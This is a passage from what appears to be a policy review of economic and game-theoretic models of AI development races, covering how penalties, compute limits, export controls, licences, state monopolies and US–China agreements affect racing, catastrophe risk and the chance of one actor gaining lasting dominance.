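Rivals may not slow down in response to a small act of restraint. In Gan's model with *N* laboratories, they slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the other gains each laboratory expects, which is three times with three laboratories and 15 times with five. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

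Publishing every discovery immediately would slow the laboratories as much as the common rule does. Each laboratory's research would advance all of them together, so none could get ahead, and each would have to weigh all the danger its research added. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, so part of the contest would remain. Publishing would also give the discoveries to foreign rivals, an effect the model omits.

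### Compute limits, mergers and public projects

Gan assumes that each laboratory has its own computing power, however many laboratories there are. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies split a fixed pool of resources, they shift towards speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more likely to be catastrophic.

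Whether a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI also depends on the number of companies. Above a critical number, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative, but companies race anyway, for the same reason as in Tan's suicide region.

In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may ask to be regulated even if they aren't public-spirited, because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. But a company that wants a common rule may not want an effective one. A leading company might prefer a rule that costs it little to follow but is expensive for newcomers.

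Limits on computing power have a less predictable effect. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger reverses at the critical number of companies. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because companies can spend more on safety as well as speed. A compute limit would then delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Above that number, the same limit would delay AGI and make it safer.

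The order of policies therefore matters. Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. If a government restricted computing power first and allowed mergers later, the restriction might become harmful.

Mergers reduce racing in this model, and once only one company is left there is no race. But that company is then certain to be first, and whether it becomes a hegemon depends on whether the government can still control it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study the danger of catastrophe, so their support for consolidation does not account for the risk of hegemony.

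They also see merit in a public project that puts safety before speed, partly because it would encourage private companies to be more cautious. But if officials began to treat the project as a way to beat a rival, that benefit would be lost and the project would become another fast competitor, and more competitors make this race more dangerous. If the project won, the state that owned it would have the lead.

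Competition can also make companies too slow to deploy AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the timing of deployment and finds that companies may depart from what is jointly best for them in two ways. They may deploy too early in pursuit of a first-mover advantage, which is more likely when their technologies are similar. Or they may wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival that takes the risk of experimenting first. A compulsory waiting period could help in the first case, but would prolong the delay in the second.

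### Knowing when rivals have stopped

A constraint on every developer can ease a race without limiting its speed if it lets companies see what their rivals are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance at the same pace and decide when to stop for good. The danger ends only when both have stopped. A company that stops keeps its current technology, but its profits shrink if its rival continues.

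If each company immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond the point at which it would stop even if its rival's technology were frozen. Suppose the companies share a fixed market, and being a year ahead multiplies a company's share relative to its rival's by about 1.22. Suppose also that the annual risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by one percentage point with each year of progress.

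When the companies are level, a company that advanced while its rival stood still would raise its profits at a rate of 10 per cent a year. The risk of disaster reaches 10 per cent a year after ten years, so neither company continues beyond that. A company whose rival never advanced would stop after about 5.2 years. Fudenberg and Koh prove that competing companies stop between these two points, which in this example means a 13 to 39 per cent chance of disaster before they stop.

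The limit can disappear if companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped. The company that stops first then loses ground for a long time while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh show that endless racing can become an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain even though both companies would rather stop together. Fast enough detection rules this out. Companies may still go past the limit while each waits for proof that the other has stopped, but the average overshoot is roughly proportional to the detection delay.

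A rule requiring every developer to report promptly when it stops frontier training could therefore prevent the worst outcome in this model without restricting anyone's speed. Bringing the companies down to 5.2 years would still require a cap or an agreement to stop earlier.

### Limits on danger and on delay

Some proposals would set a ceiling on the danger itself and let developers decide how to stay under it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both such a ceiling and a limit on delay. The model has only one laboratory, so it cannot show whether a ceiling reduces racing. The delay limit stands in for a rival. It allows no stage of progress to come more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up.

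The scenario is again the 18-month takeoff with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Whether both promises are possible depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger:

1. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Bringing it under the ceiling means halving the danger almost six times.
2. A laboratory that spent all its computing power on safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in all.
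3. Development may take at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. If safety research is less than about 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, even 30 months of it would not be enough.

Gan also gives a policy that can keep both promises. The laboratory spends a year entirely on safety, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the laboratory needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and can spend the rest on safety. The policy works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At 69 per cent, it leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. Between 57 and 69 per cent, Gan's results do not show whether any policy would work.

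Other rules fix how a laboratory uses its computing power. They cause a predictable delay without having a predictable effect on the danger. Such a rule can increase the danger if safety research achieves nothing. Gan tests one that reserves most computing power for customers and safety research. It raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous model. Making the laboratory use older models for its own research raises that chance by 16.8 points.

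Even in this case, a one-year pause at the beginning lowers the risk by 4.7 points. The first model is not very dangerous, and the computing power that accumulates during the pause lets the laboratory get through the dangerous later stages faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. The benefit of the early pause also depends on the danger of advancing growing only in proportion to speed. If rapid progress is disproportionately dangerous, catching up after a pause could raise the risk.

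A ceiling has the opposite weakness, since it limits the danger but not the delay. If safety research is half as productive as expected, a laboratory that slows down to stay under the ceiling finishes 25 months late, and if it is a quarter as productive, 52 months late. A ceiling meant to calm a domestic race could therefore erase the country's entire lead over foreign developers.

### What each instrument changes

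These models assume that the competitors are already in a race and show how a rule changes the way they run it, not how often arms races occur. Han and colleagues and Cimpeanu and colleagues measure how common carelessness is, Gan measures speed and danger, and Fudenberg and Koh measure how far companies go before they stop. When a smaller prize cuts capability research from 50 to 8.4 per cent, for example, the race becomes much less intense, but arms races do not necessarily become rarer.

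The models are more useful for comparing instruments, because each instrument acts on a different part of a developer's payoff.

| Instrument | What it changes for the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty during the race | Current revenue | Too small beside a large, near prize |
| Licence to deploy | The chance of collecting the prize | A hegemon may not need the licence |
| Tax on the prize | What the winner gains | The winner has to remain taxable |
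| Charge on speed | The gain from arriving a month earlier | The regulator has to know the right rate |
| Higher compute price or compute limit | Resources for speed and for safety | Can make AGI more dangerous when companies are few |
| Cap on capability research | The choice of speed itself | Everyone has an incentive to cheat |
| Risk ceiling | How much danger is allowed | Nobody knows how long the delay will be |
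| Deadline | How much delay is allowed | Limits how much safety the other rules can buy |

A charge on speed and a cap can produce the same pace. In Gan's scenario with three racing laboratories, charging a laboratory about 2.7 per cent of its expected payoff for each month it gained would lower the racing hurdle to the level of the common rule. But if the prize is larger than the regulator expected, laboratories will keep racing despite the charge, while a cap will still hold them to the chosen pace as long as they obey it. A larger prize also makes breaking the cap more tempting, however.

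A tax on the prize needs less information about what each laboratory is doing, because the regulator would not have to measure research or judge how dangerous a model was. Such a tax could shrink the prize by two-thirds, as in the scenario, which slows the laboratories about as much as the best common rule that allows 12 months' delay. But the regulator would have to convince the laboratories, before anyone won, that it could still collect the tax afterwards.

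The deadline makes the other instruments less effective. In Gan's scenario, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent without a deadline, but only to 47 per cent at best when delay is limited to 12 months. The rule covers the same laboratories in both cases, and the extra 41 percentage points come from the need to keep ahead of a rival that it does not bind.

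## Constraints that bind one side or freeze a lead

A government that slows its own AI laboratories cannot order foreign ones to slow down too, so critics argue that domestic limits give away the country's lead. Export controls, expensive licences and state monopolies, by contrast, hold back competitors who are already behind, which may make the leader's position permanent. In both cases, arms races can become rarer while hegemonic wins stay as frequent or become more so.

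### The argument that rules forfeit the lead

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". David Sacks complained that President Biden's AI order had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sees a narrower version of it in Beijing. It rests on four premises:

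- Rules slow the developers they bind.
- Rivals abroad do not slow down in response.
- The lead is decisive, so whoever holds it at the right moment keeps it.
- A rival's victory would be worse than the dangers the rules prevent.

If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows, so the dispute is about whether they are true. In the two-state example, a penalty on one state alone left hegemonic wins at 50 per cent, and the other state won most of them.

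### Whether rules slow developers

Abiri argues that good rules often speed companies up, and gives three examples. IBM cut the time needed to clear third-party data by 58 per cent after adopting common standards for recording where data came from. Britain's financial regulator let firms test products under supervision, which shortened authorisation by 40 per cent. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the process.

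These examples support a weaker claim than Abiri needs. Faster drug reviews show that a well-funded regulator is quicker than a poorly funded one, not that review is quicker than no review. The British firms may have done well partly because the regulator picked promising ones. Abiri also concedes that bad rules can be costly, as when the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

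How much regulation slows a laboratory depends on the rule. Audits and common testing standards might delay it only a little, but a limit on the speed of development slows it by design. In Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Elham Tabassi, Kyle Chan and Thomas Wright discuss whether existential fears are overshadowing immediate threats. That question matters here because a government could address many immediate threats, such as misuse of models already on sale, without limiting how fast laboratories develop new ones.

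### Whether rivals keep going

Since 2023, China has required security assessments for generative AI services offered to the public. Abiri reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE by about six months. Later models cleared the process within weeks, and by March 2025 China had registered 346 services. But Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft rules, which suggests that it too worries about slowing its companies. The Chinese rules mainly govern what companies release and what their models may output, so they are weak evidence that China would match an American limit on training.

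Some analysts reject the premise that China would race on while America slowed. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls it "complete BS". Chan argues in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that the two countries have such different goals for AI that it is hard to call their competition a race. If China mainly wants to put AI to use across its economy, an American slowdown would give it little reason to rush towards AGI. But a government that had shown little interest in AGI might become interested if the leading country paused just short of it.

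A rival may also slow down without choosing to. Chinese laboratories have relied partly on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American laboratories developed stronger models more slowly, their rivals would have less to copy. This would protect the American lead only while rivals depended on copying. A rival that caught up would have to do its own research, and could then move ahead.

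### How long a lead lasts

The experts consulted by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) in *AI and Geopolitics* thought China highly unlikely to catch up with the United States in AI breakthroughs. Abiri reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and private investment of $109 billion in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion.

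Abiri argues that leads erode because companies publish models that anyone can download, researchers change employers, and the same performance keeps getting cheaper. The price of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports more recent estimates by Bloomberg Intelligence. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, also gives more recent figures.

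| Date | American lead (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 9.3 | Abiri |
| February 2025 | 1.7 | Abiri |
| Average over the year before the 2026 estimates | 10 to 15 | ChinaTechNews |
| May 2026 | 9 | ChinaTechNews |
| June 2026 | 6 | ChinaTechNews |
| October 2026 | About 3 | China Daily |

Bloomberg Intelligence called a gap of 6 per cent a record low, but Chatbot Arena had shown a gap of 1.7 per cent over a year earlier, so the two figures must measure different things and do not form a single series. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes the researcher Samm Sacks, who in September 2026 called the gap "narrow and fragile". By late November the outlook had changed again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and lists export controls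 and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

When a rule slows the leading country, its lead in months matters more than its lead in test scores. If the United States is nine months ahead and a rule slows its progress by 25%, a rival at full speed gains three months a year and catches up in three years. If the lead is only three months, the rival catches up in one. A country can therefore slow down briefly and keep part of its lead, but only if the lead is long enough.

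Abiri's evidence that leads are short therefore weakens the claim that deregulation brings lasting dominance, but it also means that a modest one-sided slowdown could put the rival in front. Being a few months behind would matter little if leads kept shrinking. The critics fear that at some point leads will stop shrinking, and the record since 2023 cannot settle whether they will, because AI that rapidly improves itself could end the pattern.

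### Whether a rival's victory is worse

Abiri responds to the fourth premise by arguing that an unregulated race creates dangers at home whoever is ahead. In the near term these are cyberattacks and disinformation, then help with making biological weapons, and eventually AGI that its developers cannot control. If rivals acquire the same capabilities a few months later, the leader has accepted these dangers for a brief advantage.

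Whether a country should accept these constraints depends heavily on what its rival does. Roussel and colleagues give governments a choice between pausing completely and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Suppose a state counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and domination by its rival as a loss of 50. If a pause by both would remove the danger, a state that races alone accepts an expected loss of 15 to win. Pausing is then better as long as it raises the chance that the rival dominates by less than 30 percentage points.

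The calculation changes if the rival is certain to race. A state that pauses still faces the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and certain domination if no catastrophe happens, so its expected loss is 57.5. If it races with an even chance of winning and the risk stays at 15 per cent, its expected loss is 36.25. Racing is better unless the competition raises the risk above about 43 per cent. The argument against one-sided rules is therefore strongest when the rival will race regardless and two racers create little more danger than one.

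### When a laggard gambles

A one-sided constraint also changes the gap between competitors, which affects how recklessly they behave. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better.

Each state's knowledge starts at level 1 or 2 and may rise by one level in each period. A state can deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or a weaker version that it understands better. More power raises both the chance of winning and the risk of a disaster that harms both states. At level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −*e*, where *e* is again enmity.

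Suppose a laggard at level 1 would win 30 per cent of the time if it deployed now, cause a disaster 20 per cent of the time, and otherwise achieve nothing. For simplicity, assume it is certain to lose if it never deploys. Its expected loss is then *e* if it waits and 0.2 + 0.5*e* if it makes one attempt, since half the time the attempt achieves nothing and the laggard goes on to lose. The attempt is worthwhile when *e* is above 0.4.

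If the laggard catches up to level 2, either state can deploy a version as powerful as the old one but with a disaster risk of only 5 per cent. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning later, so the expected loss is 0.5*e* from waiting and 0.05 + 0.25*e* from one attempt. Deploying is worthwhile when *e* is above 0.2.

| Enmity | Laggard one level behind | States level with each other |
|---|---|---|
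| 0.1 | Waits | Wait |
| 0.3 | Waits | Deploy at a 5% risk |
| 0.6 | Deploys at a 20% risk | Deploy at a 5% risk |

Catching up makes the contest more dangerous when enmity is 0.3 and less dangerous when it is 0.6. Stafford and colleagues prove that the full model has this pattern when the cautious version carries little risk and knowledge grows either very slowly or very fast. Their calculations suggest that the pattern holds more widely.

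The laggard is most dangerous when it is hostile and also close enough behind to have a real chance of winning. If it would win only 5 per cent of the time, with the same 20 per cent risk of disaster, it gambles only when enmity is above 0.8.

This partly conflicts with Emery-Xu and colleagues, who found that states cut their precautions drastically when they discover they are close. In their model, states choose how careful to be in a single contest. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states can also wait and learn, so a state that catches up gains a safer way to compete.

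A constraint on the leader narrows the gap. When enmity is high, this could let a desperate laggard catch up and stop gambling. When enmity is moderate, it could prompt a rival that had been content to wait to start competing. A constraint on the laggard widens the gap, which could persuade it to give up, or could lead a rival that was cautious while the two sides were level to start gambling out of frustration.

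The constraint can also raise enmity. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese AI risk provoking a conflict. In the example, controls that kept China one level behind but raised enmity from 0.3 to 0.6 would lead it to gamble instead of wait. Greater enmity never makes the contest safer in this model, so Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may be a better policy than trying to adjust the gap.

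Making the technology safer can also raise the chance that the race ends in disaster, because states may deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. In one calculation, with enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, neither state deploys while the gap remains if the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent. If better safety research brings that risk below about 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

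Here too, preventing disasters makes wins more frequent. Narrowing the gap can also change who wins, since two equally matched states have equal chances.

### How a temporary lead becomes permanent

Stafford and colleagues take it for granted that the first state to succeed gains a decisive advantage. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks when an early lead in AGI would last. The model, published by RAND, follows a leader and a follower, each of which may be a country or a bloc, and tracks four gaps between them:

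- The quality gap, *x*, is the difference in how good their AI is.
- The deployment gap, *z*, is the difference in how widely they use it.
- The hardware gap, *h*, is the difference in their capacity to run it.
- The income gap, *y*, results from the other gaps and from differences in ordinary capital.

The gaps are logarithms, so each increase of about 0.7 doubles the leader's advantage. Once the initial head start has ended, and while hardware is plentiful, the gaps change according to

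d*x*/d*t* = *βz* − *ax*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* − *bz*

d*h*/d*t* = *μy* − *ch*

Wider use teaches developers how to improve their AI (*β*), better AI spreads more widely (*ρ*), and higher income pays for more hardware (*μ*). Imitation and catching up close the gaps at rates *a*, *b* and *c*. The first two equations have the same form as Richardson's arms race model. A lead runs away if *βρ* exceeds *ab*, which is also the same condition as in Richardson's model. It also runs away if *a* is negative, meaning that better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

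Hardware limits the leader when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. The leader can then use its AI, and learn from that use, only as much as its hardware allows. If investment responds quickly to income, a lead that would otherwise fade grows when *βμ* exceeds *a*(*c* − *μ*). For the lead to grow, the leader has to turn its extra income into hardware fast enough to outpace the follower's efforts to catch up.

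One of Sytsma's illustrative cases shows how much the brake can matter. In it, *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0.15, *β* is 0.2, *ρ* is 0.4 and *μ* is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, *βρ* is 0.08 and *ab* is 0.0225, so the gap grows and eventually doubles about every five years. With scarce hardware, *βμ* is 0.01 and *a*(*c* − *μ*) is 0.015, so the gap shrinks but takes about 32 years to halve.

These two hardware conditions combine with fast or slow investment to give four regimes. Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap, but it cannot make a growing technology lead fade when hardware is plentiful.

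### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with settings drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome when investment responds quickly.

| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Leader at least 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
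| 3 months | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |

A longer head start makes extreme leads more common but hardly changes how often leads fade. With slow investment, the share of extreme leads rises from 38.8 to 58.4 per cent over the same range. In this model, a regulation that shortened the leader's head start from 24 months to three would result in fewer extreme leads but about as many lasting ones.

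However, "lasting" covers very different outcomes. When the lead grew without reaching 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years, which few people would call hegemony. The 100-fold leads are much closer to hegemony, but Sytsma notes that even a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can coerce its rival.

The percentages also depend heavily on the assumed chance of an intelligence explosion. Sytsma let quality gaps range from closing at 30 per cent a year to reinforcing themselves at 50 per cent, with every value equally likely, so about five-eighths of the runs include an intelligence explosion. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme leads. An extreme lead occurred in roughly 78 per cent of the runs with an explosion and 5 per cent of the runs without one.

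If the chance of an intelligence explosion were set at only 25 per cent, these rates would give extreme leads in about 24 per cent of runs instead of 51 per cent.

The simulations also assume that AGI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it. The leader can start ahead in quality, deployment and hardware, but never behind in any of them. But Pavel and colleagues' experts expected the United States to make the breakthroughs, while China might be better at putting existing AI to work. A rival with wider deployment could learn more from use and so catch up in quality.

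### Export controls

Sytsma tests whether a follower can stop a leader's advantage from growing, but does not test restrictions that the leader places on the follower. In the strongest version, called full-stack denial, once the leader is five times as rich as the follower, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to expand its hardware. A weaker policy, containment, limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI.

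| Policy at full strength | Extreme leads avoided with an intelligence explosion (%) | Extreme leads avoided without one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment | 0.8 | 19.3 |

With an intelligence explosion, strong denial that begins early avoids about a quarter of the extreme leads, but that share falls quickly with delay. A follower who believes this model therefore has reason to act before its position becomes hopeless, which is also when a frustrated laggard is most likely to gamble.

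In 2026 the leader controls exports, and the equations imply that this can help freeze its lead. In the illustrative case, scarce hardware stops the lead from growing. If export controls deprive the follower of chips until the hardware gap exceeds the deployment gap, scarcity no longer has this effect, and the lead grows until deployment catches up with hardware again. Controls can also slow the follower's recovery. If *c* falls from 0.15 to 0.10, the lead grows even with scarce hardware, although it would take about 59 years to double. Limiting both sides' hardware avoids this problem as long as the limit does not widen the gap between them.

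All this assumes that export controls work. In Open to Debate's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?*, Paul Triolo argues that they are failing and will not bring American dominance. Abiri reports that Chinese companies responded by stockpiling chips, renting computing power through the cloud and making their models more efficient. DeepSeek used chips that American rules had restricted to train the model that startled the industry in January 2025. Training reportedly cost about $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, though the full cost of development was probably much higher.

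Ahmed reports a widening gap, so controls may hurt more now than they did then. They could also hold China back for several years while pushing it to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. The hardware gap would then widen before eventually closing, and a hegemonic win would depend on whether AGI arrived before then.

### Licences and state monopolies

A licence can freeze a lead inside a country even if the rule is the same for everyone. If meeting its conditions costs $50 million, a start-up with a $100 million budget must spend half of it, while a laboratory with a $10 billion budget spends only half a per cent. Small banks faced this problem under the Dodd-Frank Act. According to Abiri, ninety per cent of them reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering mortgage products and credit lines. Scaling the requirements to the danger of the model would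 reduce this effect but not remove it at the frontier, because every serious challenger there builds dangerous models.

A state monopoly goes further. In one of Pavel and colleagues' scenarios, fear of catastrophe leads the American government to seize control of AI development, perhaps with close allies such as Britain. It uses nationalisation and sweeping regulation to monopolise computing resources, data centres, advanced algorithms and talent. American companies can no longer race each other because the state has taken over their work.

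Other governments may start their own AI programmes for fear of being left behind, and countries that cannot keep up may see their economies suffer. Although the government would have taken control to make AI safer, its rivals might see this as an attempt to dominate them. The policy therefore ends a race between companies but may start one between states, which have armies and intelligence services as well as laboratories.

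Pavel and colleagues wrote the scenario to prompt discussion with experts and did not estimate its probability. They also doubted that any government could contain AI by controlling its inputs, because data and computing power were widely available. If they were right, the monopoly would alarm rivals without holding them back. A monopoly that did control the necessary chips would alarm rivals more and make it harder for them to catch up.

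### Fewer races and more concentration

Reducing the number of competitors usually reduces the number of possible races, but it also leaves fewer rivals to check whoever decides to race. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when having fewer competitors makes hegemonic wins more frequent.

Suppose each competitor races with a probability of one half, whatever the others do. A lone racer always becomes a hegemon, while a race between two or more produces a hegemon 30 per cent of the time.

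| Competitors | Arms races (%) | Lone racers (%) | Hegemonic wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69 | 25 | 46 |
| 3 | 50 | 38 | 53 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 58 |

Cutting the number of competitors from four to two removes almost two thirds of arms races but makes hegemonic wins about a quarter more frequent. The increase in hegemonic wins disappears if competition rarely protects anyone from a hegemon. If more than 57 per cent of races produced a hegemon, cutting the number to two would make hegemonic wins less frequent too.

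The effect also disappears if the remaining competitors become less likely to race. With only one rival to watch, each might race with a probability of 30 per cent instead of 50. Races would then fall to 9 per cent and hegemonic wins to about 45 per cent, slightly below the figure for four competitors. Consolidation could have this result if competitors race because they cannot watch so many rivals at once, but not if they race because the prize is large.

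Which developers remain matters as well as how many. If licensing leaves only two companies, both in the same country, they still answer to one government. Under a state monopoly, the government both leads in AI and commands the army, and other states have no authority to restrain it.

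## Agreements between states and the problem of checking them

No court or police force can make the United States or China accept a common constraint or keep to one. An agreement between them will therefore hold only if each side expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. This expectation depends on how soon the other side would notice a violation and what it could still do about it by then.

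### Punishing a cheat

Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma every year with the same payoffs as earlier. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a state that races alone gets 5. Both follow a grim trigger strategy, holding back until the other side races and then racing forever. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 every year, while a state that breaks it gets 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year.

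Let *δ* be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. A state does at least as well by keeping the agreement when

*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

so the agreement can hold if next year counts at least half as much as this one. Slow detection makes it harder to sustain. If a cheat collects 5 for four years before its rival notices, *δ* has to be at least 0.84.

A decisive prize does more damage. Suppose the first year of racing alone has a probability *q* of producing a hegemonic win, after which the winner collects 5 every year because nobody can punish it. The condition becomes

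*δ* ≥ 0.5/(1 − *q*)

If *q* is a quarter, *δ* must be at least 0.67. If *q* is a half, even the most patient state would cheat, because a patient state also highly values many years of dominance. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint broke down near the end because few rounds of punishment remained. Restraint can also fail in this model, where the rounds never end, because the victim may lose the power to punish.

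When *q* is a quarter, a violation produces a single winner a quarter of the time and otherwise starts the arms race that the agreement had prevented.

### A contest with no finishing line

The threat of a race is a much better deterrent when nobody can win outright. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, and suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety does.

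Suppose that racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at 10 per cent, that *g* is one half, and that the risk is the same however far ahead of safety the firms go. The formulas then give three cases:

- **Risk below 5 per cent a year.** Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- **Risk between 5 and 10 per cent.** Both racing and pacing are equilibria.
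- **Risk above 10 per cent.** Pacing is an equilibrium, but racing whatever happens is not.

The lower boundary is a risk of 5 per cent. Profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by 5 per cent if both keep to the safe pace, so a greater risk outweighs the extra growth from racing. The upper boundary is a risk of 10 per cent and applies to a firm whose rival races regardless. Slowing to the safe pace reduces that firm's growth by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it avoids a larger risk.

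In the middle case, a grim trigger can sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. The firms need no further patience, because each sees at once if the other starts racing and can respond before the other gains anything. Faster safety research also helps, because a firm that keeps pace with safety then gives up less growth. If *g* is 0.8, the boundaries fall to 2 and 4 per cent.

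Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see a rival's new model only when the rival deploys it. With a discount rate of 15 per cent and a risk of 6 per cent a year, pacing can survive a delay of about 2.1 years. If the risk is 5.5 per cent, it can survive a delay of only about one year. A firm that races in secret for two years also keeps a lead equal to one year of full-speed progress after its rival responds.

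When pacing holds in this model, it prevents an arms race permanently. If one firm cheats, the race starts when the other finds out. The cheater keeps a lasting advantage but doesn't win hegemony, because the model has no prize that would put the leader beyond its rival's reach. The result is therefore too optimistic for states that expect AGI to be decisive. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium however long cheating takes to detect, so the firms still have to coordinate on pacing.

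### Sabotage before the finish

If a winner need not fear punishment, rivals have to punish a state that cheats before it wins. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance. In the repeated game, suppose a state that cheats would win half the time, and sabotage would prevent four out of five of those wins. Then *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the agreement can hold if *δ* is at least 0.56.

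It is unclear whether a state could carry out a threat to sabotage its rival. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher argues that the threat is not credible because neither country has an adequate means of attack short of nuclear weapons. The state would also have to know that its rival was close to winning, which is hard to detect.

If sabotage is easy, states may sabotage each other before anyone violates an agreement. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study, models the United States and China as players in a game. In the one-round version, economic growth is highest when both countries cooperate, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

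Root then adds three complications that each make the rivalry worse: "wonder weapons" that might come with an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and pre-emptive strikes. Repetition therefore has the opposite effect to the one it has under a grim trigger, probably because an advantage gained in one round can carry over into the next, which rewards the state that strikes first.

Cooperation becomes possible in the last version, which adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to other actors. They can change a government's calculation even if each round seems fairly safe. For example, a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe per round becomes a 46 per cent chance over 20 rounds.

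Mutual sabotage is hard to classify, since two countries that damage each other's laboratories may both be developing AI more slowly. If arms races are identified by the speed of development, a serious conflict of this kind might not be counted as one. A hegemonic win might also be less likely while both countries keep up the sabotage. An agreement to stop would end the conflict if both sides kept it, but a side that secretly continued could build a lead while the other blamed its failures on bad luck.

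### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader in AI could reward restraint instead of punishing violations. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether the leader could share some of its knowledge with a laggard that stops pursuing the most powerful systems. They take the idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

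In the model, each of two states decides in every period whether to do research. Research can produce a discovery, and it can also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race. The state that discovers it first benefits in every later period, while the other suffers a continuing loss.

Under the agreement, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one piece of older knowledge, so both advance and the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds knowledge or the laggard starts researching, both go back to racing.

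The leader gains because it is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets knowledge that the leader has already developed and tested. Both suffer fewer accidents, since only one state is experimenting.

Whether both states will agree depends on the gap between them. In one example, research succeeds 40 per cent of the time, each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative, and the harm from losing is four times the benefit from winning.

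| Gap in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Willing to share | Unwilling to stop | Race |
| 2 | Willing to share | Willing to stop | Agreement |
| 3 or more | Unwilling to share | Willing to stop | Race |

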